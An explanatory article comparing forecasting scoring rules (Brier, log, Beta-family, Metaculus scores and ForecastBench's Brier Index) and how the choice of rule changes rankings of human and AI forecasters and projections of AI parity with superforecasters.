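Merkle and Steyvers used forecasts of events such as changes of national leaders and new conflicts, which members of the public had made on a research website. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so few had answered the same ones. Merkle and Steyvers found ten who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions and ranked these forecasters by Brier score, log loss and Beta(9,3), a rule that emphasizes high decision thresholds.

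| Rank by Brier | Brier score | Rank by log | Log loss | Rank by Beta(9,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.78 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 10 | 1.08 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.49 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 9 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 8 | 0.99 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 4 | 0.70 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 7 | 0.94 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 6 | 0.87 | 10 |

The Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The forecaster ranked third by Brier came last by log because they tended to give extreme probabilities, and a few of these were badly wrong. Over 21 questions, giving 0.1% to an event that then happens adds 0.33 to a forecaster's average log loss, so two such misses would cover the gap between first and last place. Each such miss adds 0.05 to the average Brier score, and it would take nearly five to cover the gap between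 first and last place by Brier.

The choice of rule also affects whether these people seem to have any skill. Someone who said 50% every time would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. Two of the ten did worse than that by Brier score, but seven did worse by log loss.

Removing the reckless forecaster who fell from third to last raises the correlation from 0.15 to only 0.38, so that person doesn't explain the whole disagreement. But ten people are too few to measure a correlation well, and a rough 95% interval around 0.15 runs from about −0.5 to 0.7.

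Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 people, each of whom had answered at least eight questions, with the average forecast on the same questions. The average forecast beat 519 of them (83%) on the Brier score. Under Beta(0.4, 3.45), which emphasizes low thresholds, it beat only 333 (53%). A "yes" outcome in these data meant a change from the status quo. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that did happen, which Beta(0.4, 3.45) penalizes heavily.

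In this larger test, the average forecast beat just over 80% of people under every rule with α = β that Merkle and Steyvers tried, including Brier and log. The conclusion changed only under strongly asymmetric rules, and Merkle and Steyvers do not recommend Beta(0.4, 3.45), which hardly distinguishes between reports above about 70%.

### Why the exam rankings agreed

Bickel found much closer agreement between rules in five years of exam results from a decision analysis course at Stanford. The 1,030 students gave a probability to each of the four possible answers on each of 15 questions. The rank correlation for total exam scores was 0.991 between the log and quadratic (Brier) rules and 0.992 between the log and spherical rules.

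On one question, though, a tenth of the class would have dropped by at least 21% of the ranking if the instructor had used the quadratic (Brier) rule instead of the log rule. This can happen because the questions had more than two possible answers. Suppose one student gives 50% to the right answer and 50% to one wrong answer, while another gives 45% to the right answer and divides the rest equally among the three wrong ones. The first student has the better log score, but the second has the better Brier and spherical scores. Bickel thinks students would find it unfair for the second student to score higher, and he prefers the log score for exams.

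The exam correlations may have been so high partly because the instructor used the log rule for scoring. This gave students a good reason to avoid probabilities near zero, and without extreme misses, the rules' rankings tend to differ less. In a 1970 weather forecasting experiment that Bickel re-examined, the 30 participants instead received feedback based on the quadratic rule. The correlation between the quadratic and log rankings was lower, at 0.876, and one participant ranked 15 places higher under the spherical rule than under the log rule. The people and questions also differed, so the feedback may not be the cause.

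### Is a good score the same as good forecasting?

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, doubt that ordinary proper scores are suitable for comparing experts. They analyzed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. The forecasts were of quantities rather than yes/no events, and each gave a median and a 90% range. Nane and Cooke compared two tests of calibration, one from Cooke's own method and one based on the continuous ranked probability score, but did not rank the experts by Brier or log score. The two tests often gave quite different results for the same expert, partly because the second does not detect whether an expert's errors are all in the same direction.

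Nane and Cooke base their objection to the Brier and log scores on an invented example in which two experts each forecast rain on 1,000 days. Both say 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first expert is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with forecasts below 50% and 99% of those with forecasts above 50%. The second expert is badly calibrated but has a much better Brier score (0.09 against 0.17) and log score (−0.32 against −0.50). They conclude that high resolution, the ability to separate rainy days from dry ones, can outweigh very poor calibration.

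The scores are right for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Even a user who takes the second expert's numbers at face value does at least as well as with the first expert's, whatever their decision threshold, so every proper rule gives the second expert at least as good a score as the first.

The rules disagree when the second expert is worse at separating rainy days from dry ones. Suppose it rains on 16% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 84% of the other days.

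| Judge | Calibrated expert | Second expert | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.168 | 0.163 | Second expert |
| Log score | −0.504 | −0.517 | Calibrated expert |
| Average loss, user with a 10% threshold | 0.045 | 0.056 | Calibrated expert |
| Average loss, user with a 50% threshold | 0.125 | 0.080 | Second expert |

### What re-scoring can show

Re-scoring shows how much a ranking depends on the rule, but it can't show which ranking is right, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the events. It also keeps the reports fixed, although people who expected a different rule might have researched rare events more carefully or avoided extreme reports. Re-scoring is fairer to an AI system that wasn't trained on a scoring rule or told how it would be scored, since its reports could not have depended on the rule.

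Rankings also change somewhat by chance, even when the rule stays the same. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, used 25 rounds of questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. Brier rankings based on two random halves of the questions agreed at 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Results can also depend more on the questions than on the forecasters. In one of the studies that Nane and Cooke analyzed, 20 experts estimated 16 quantities related to ice sheets. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in how high the true value fell within an expert's stated range, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

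### Metaculus: scores based on the log

Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score. It says it prefers log to Brier because log is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and forecasting important unlikely events is one of its main goals.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for its Baseline score on a yes/no question, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened:

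100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2.

A report of 50% scores 0, and a report of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects an average score of +28 for reporting 80%, +21 for reporting 90% and −34 for reporting 99%.

The platform accepts only reports between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible Baseline score is −897. One such miss cancels the gains from 13 correct reports of 80%. Reporting 5% instead of 0.1% would have given a score of −332. The same change would improve the Brier score only from 0.998 to 0.903.

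A Baseline score above zero doesn't necessarily show skill. In Mantic's post for Thinking Machines, a forecaster who always reported 18.8% would have scored 22.3, about half of what Mantic's model scored after training. The 18.8% is the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament.

The Peer score measures how much better a forecaster did than everyone else on the same question:

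100 × (ln p − the average of ln p for the other forecasters).

If three people say 80%, 60% and 50% and the event happens, their Peer scores are +38, −5 and −33. The scores always add up to zero. A forecaster can't change the others' log scores, so an honest report still gives the best expected Peer score. Everyone gets a good log score on an easy question, and subtracting the others' average removes most of that advantage.

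Metaculus tournaments divide prize money in proportion to the square of each participant's total Peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Squaring slightly rewards risk, because the expected square of a total is its squared mean plus its variance. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

Metaculus usually averages a forecaster's score over the whole period when a question is open, which creates another possible loophole. Suppose Alex has a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and, if Alex keeps the job, 5% for the other 51 weeks. If Metaculus averaged only over the time until the answer was known, this forecast would earn 36 points on average, while saying 99% this week instead would earn 68.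 Metaculus therefore gives a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date. Under this rule, the honest forecast earns 56 points on average and the exaggerated one earns 48.

Metaculus runs an AI forecasting benchmark called FutureEval. It gives models current news and ranks them by a skill score based on their Peer scores against each other. The scale sets OpenAI's older model GPT-4o at zero. Metaculus counts only the forecasts a model makes within a year of its first one, because models tend to get worse as their training data becomes outdated.

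### ForecastBench and the Brier Index

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses the Brier score instead. It takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and generates others automatically from data such as stock prices and economic statistics. Its main human comparison group is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

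The superforecasters and the latest AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.10 on questions where others average 0.12, and another scores 0.15 on questions where others average 0.20. The first has the better raw score, but the second beat the others' average by more. If the adjustment doesn't depend on a forecaster's own reports, it doesn't change the incentive to report honestly.

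In 2026 the institute began to publish a converted score, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

They introduced the new scale because few readers know what a Brier score of 0.086 means or whether a gap of 0.017 is large. On this scale, perfect forecasts get 100%, always saying 50% gets 50%, and being certain and wrong every time gets 0%. At the time, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 converted to 70.6%, and the best AI systems' 0.103 converted to 67.9%.

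An index of 70.6% means that a forecaster scored the same as someone who always gave 70.6% to events that happened and 29.4% to events that did not. It doesn't measure how often the forecaster was right. A forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every other event is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of 51%.

A reader's comment under the post rightly questions Kučinskas and colleagues' claim that the index is strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, which rewards false certainty. With many questions, the problem almost disappears. If a forecaster answers 100 independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, reporting about 70.2% on each gives the best expected index. This incentive is too small to matter on a large benchmark, but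 averaging indexes calculated separately for each question would give a bad reward for training.

### How the index moved a forecast about AI

The institute used a straight-line trend to project when AI systems would match superforecasters. Using the Brier Index instead of Brier scores moved the projected date from March 2027 to May 2027, although the forecasts and the leaderboard order did not change.

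The date moved because steady improvement in the Brier score would make the index rise faster and faster. Improving a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.19 raises the index by 1.1 points, while improving it from 0.10 to 0.09 raises it by 1.6. A straight line fitted to the index leaves out this acceleration, so it reaches the superforecasters' level later. Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong evidence about which score improves more steadily.

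The two-month shift was small compared with the other uncertainties. The 95% interval for the new date ran from April 2026 to May 2028. An earlier update, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, used Brier scores and had projected parity for November 2026.

Parity with superforecasters probably came before any of these dates. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system scored best of the three and also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgment about unusual events.

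The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends heavily on the difficulty adjustment, which is an important weakness. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes this criticism. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

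On Metaculus's scale, people still seemed to be ahead that summer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated the best AI systems were at about 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professional forecasters. The AI estimate extended an earlier trend and added an allowance for the software that developers build around their models. Some people in the field thought it was too low.

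The two benchmarks use different questions and different human forecasters, so their results don't show that AI does better under Brier than under log. To test the effect of the rule, someone would have to score the same AI forecasts under both rules.

### Do AI systems change places?

The Brier-trained and log-trained models in the five-rule experiment ranked in opposite order under the two scores, but the gaps were too small to mean much. Comparable evidence is hard to find for the systems on public leaderboards.

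A larger reversal could easily happen if one system sometimes gives extreme probabilities. Suppose two systems answer 100 questions. On one question, the first system gives the event a probability of 0.1%, the second gives it 5%, and the event happens. The first system has the better average Brier score if its other 99 forecasts are better by an average of just over 0.001. To have the better log score, it needs those forecasts to be better by an average of 0.04, which is nearly as much as the model in the five-rule experiment gained from training on the log score.

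Anyone can check for such reversals if a benchmark publishes every forecast and outcome. The clipping limit can also affect the ranking. If both systems' reports were clipped at 5% before scoring, the difference between their scores on that question would disappear.

### What most machine-learning papers report

Outside forecasting benchmarks, researchers seldom use the Brier score or log loss to judge their models. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among the papers' evaluations of binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, fewer than 15% used Brier scores and fewer than 5% used log loss.

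| Conference | Papers reporting accuracy | Most common measure |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 55.8% | Accuracy |
| FAccT | 61.3% | Accuracy |
| CHIL | 33.6% | AUC (78.8%) |

The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the papers. A stronger model confirmed the general pattern, and the researchers checked a few papers themselves. They found the results for accuracy and AUC reliable, but in one paper the model had arguably misclassified a training loss as an evaluation measure.

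Some of these papers may not have needed a proper score, for example if the system's users only see a yes or no. But neither accuracy nor AUC measures whether a stated 70% risk is really closer to 40%, which matters to a doctor or judge who relies on the number. Developers usually train such classifiers on log loss or squared error, so they already have the probabilities needed to report a proper score as well.
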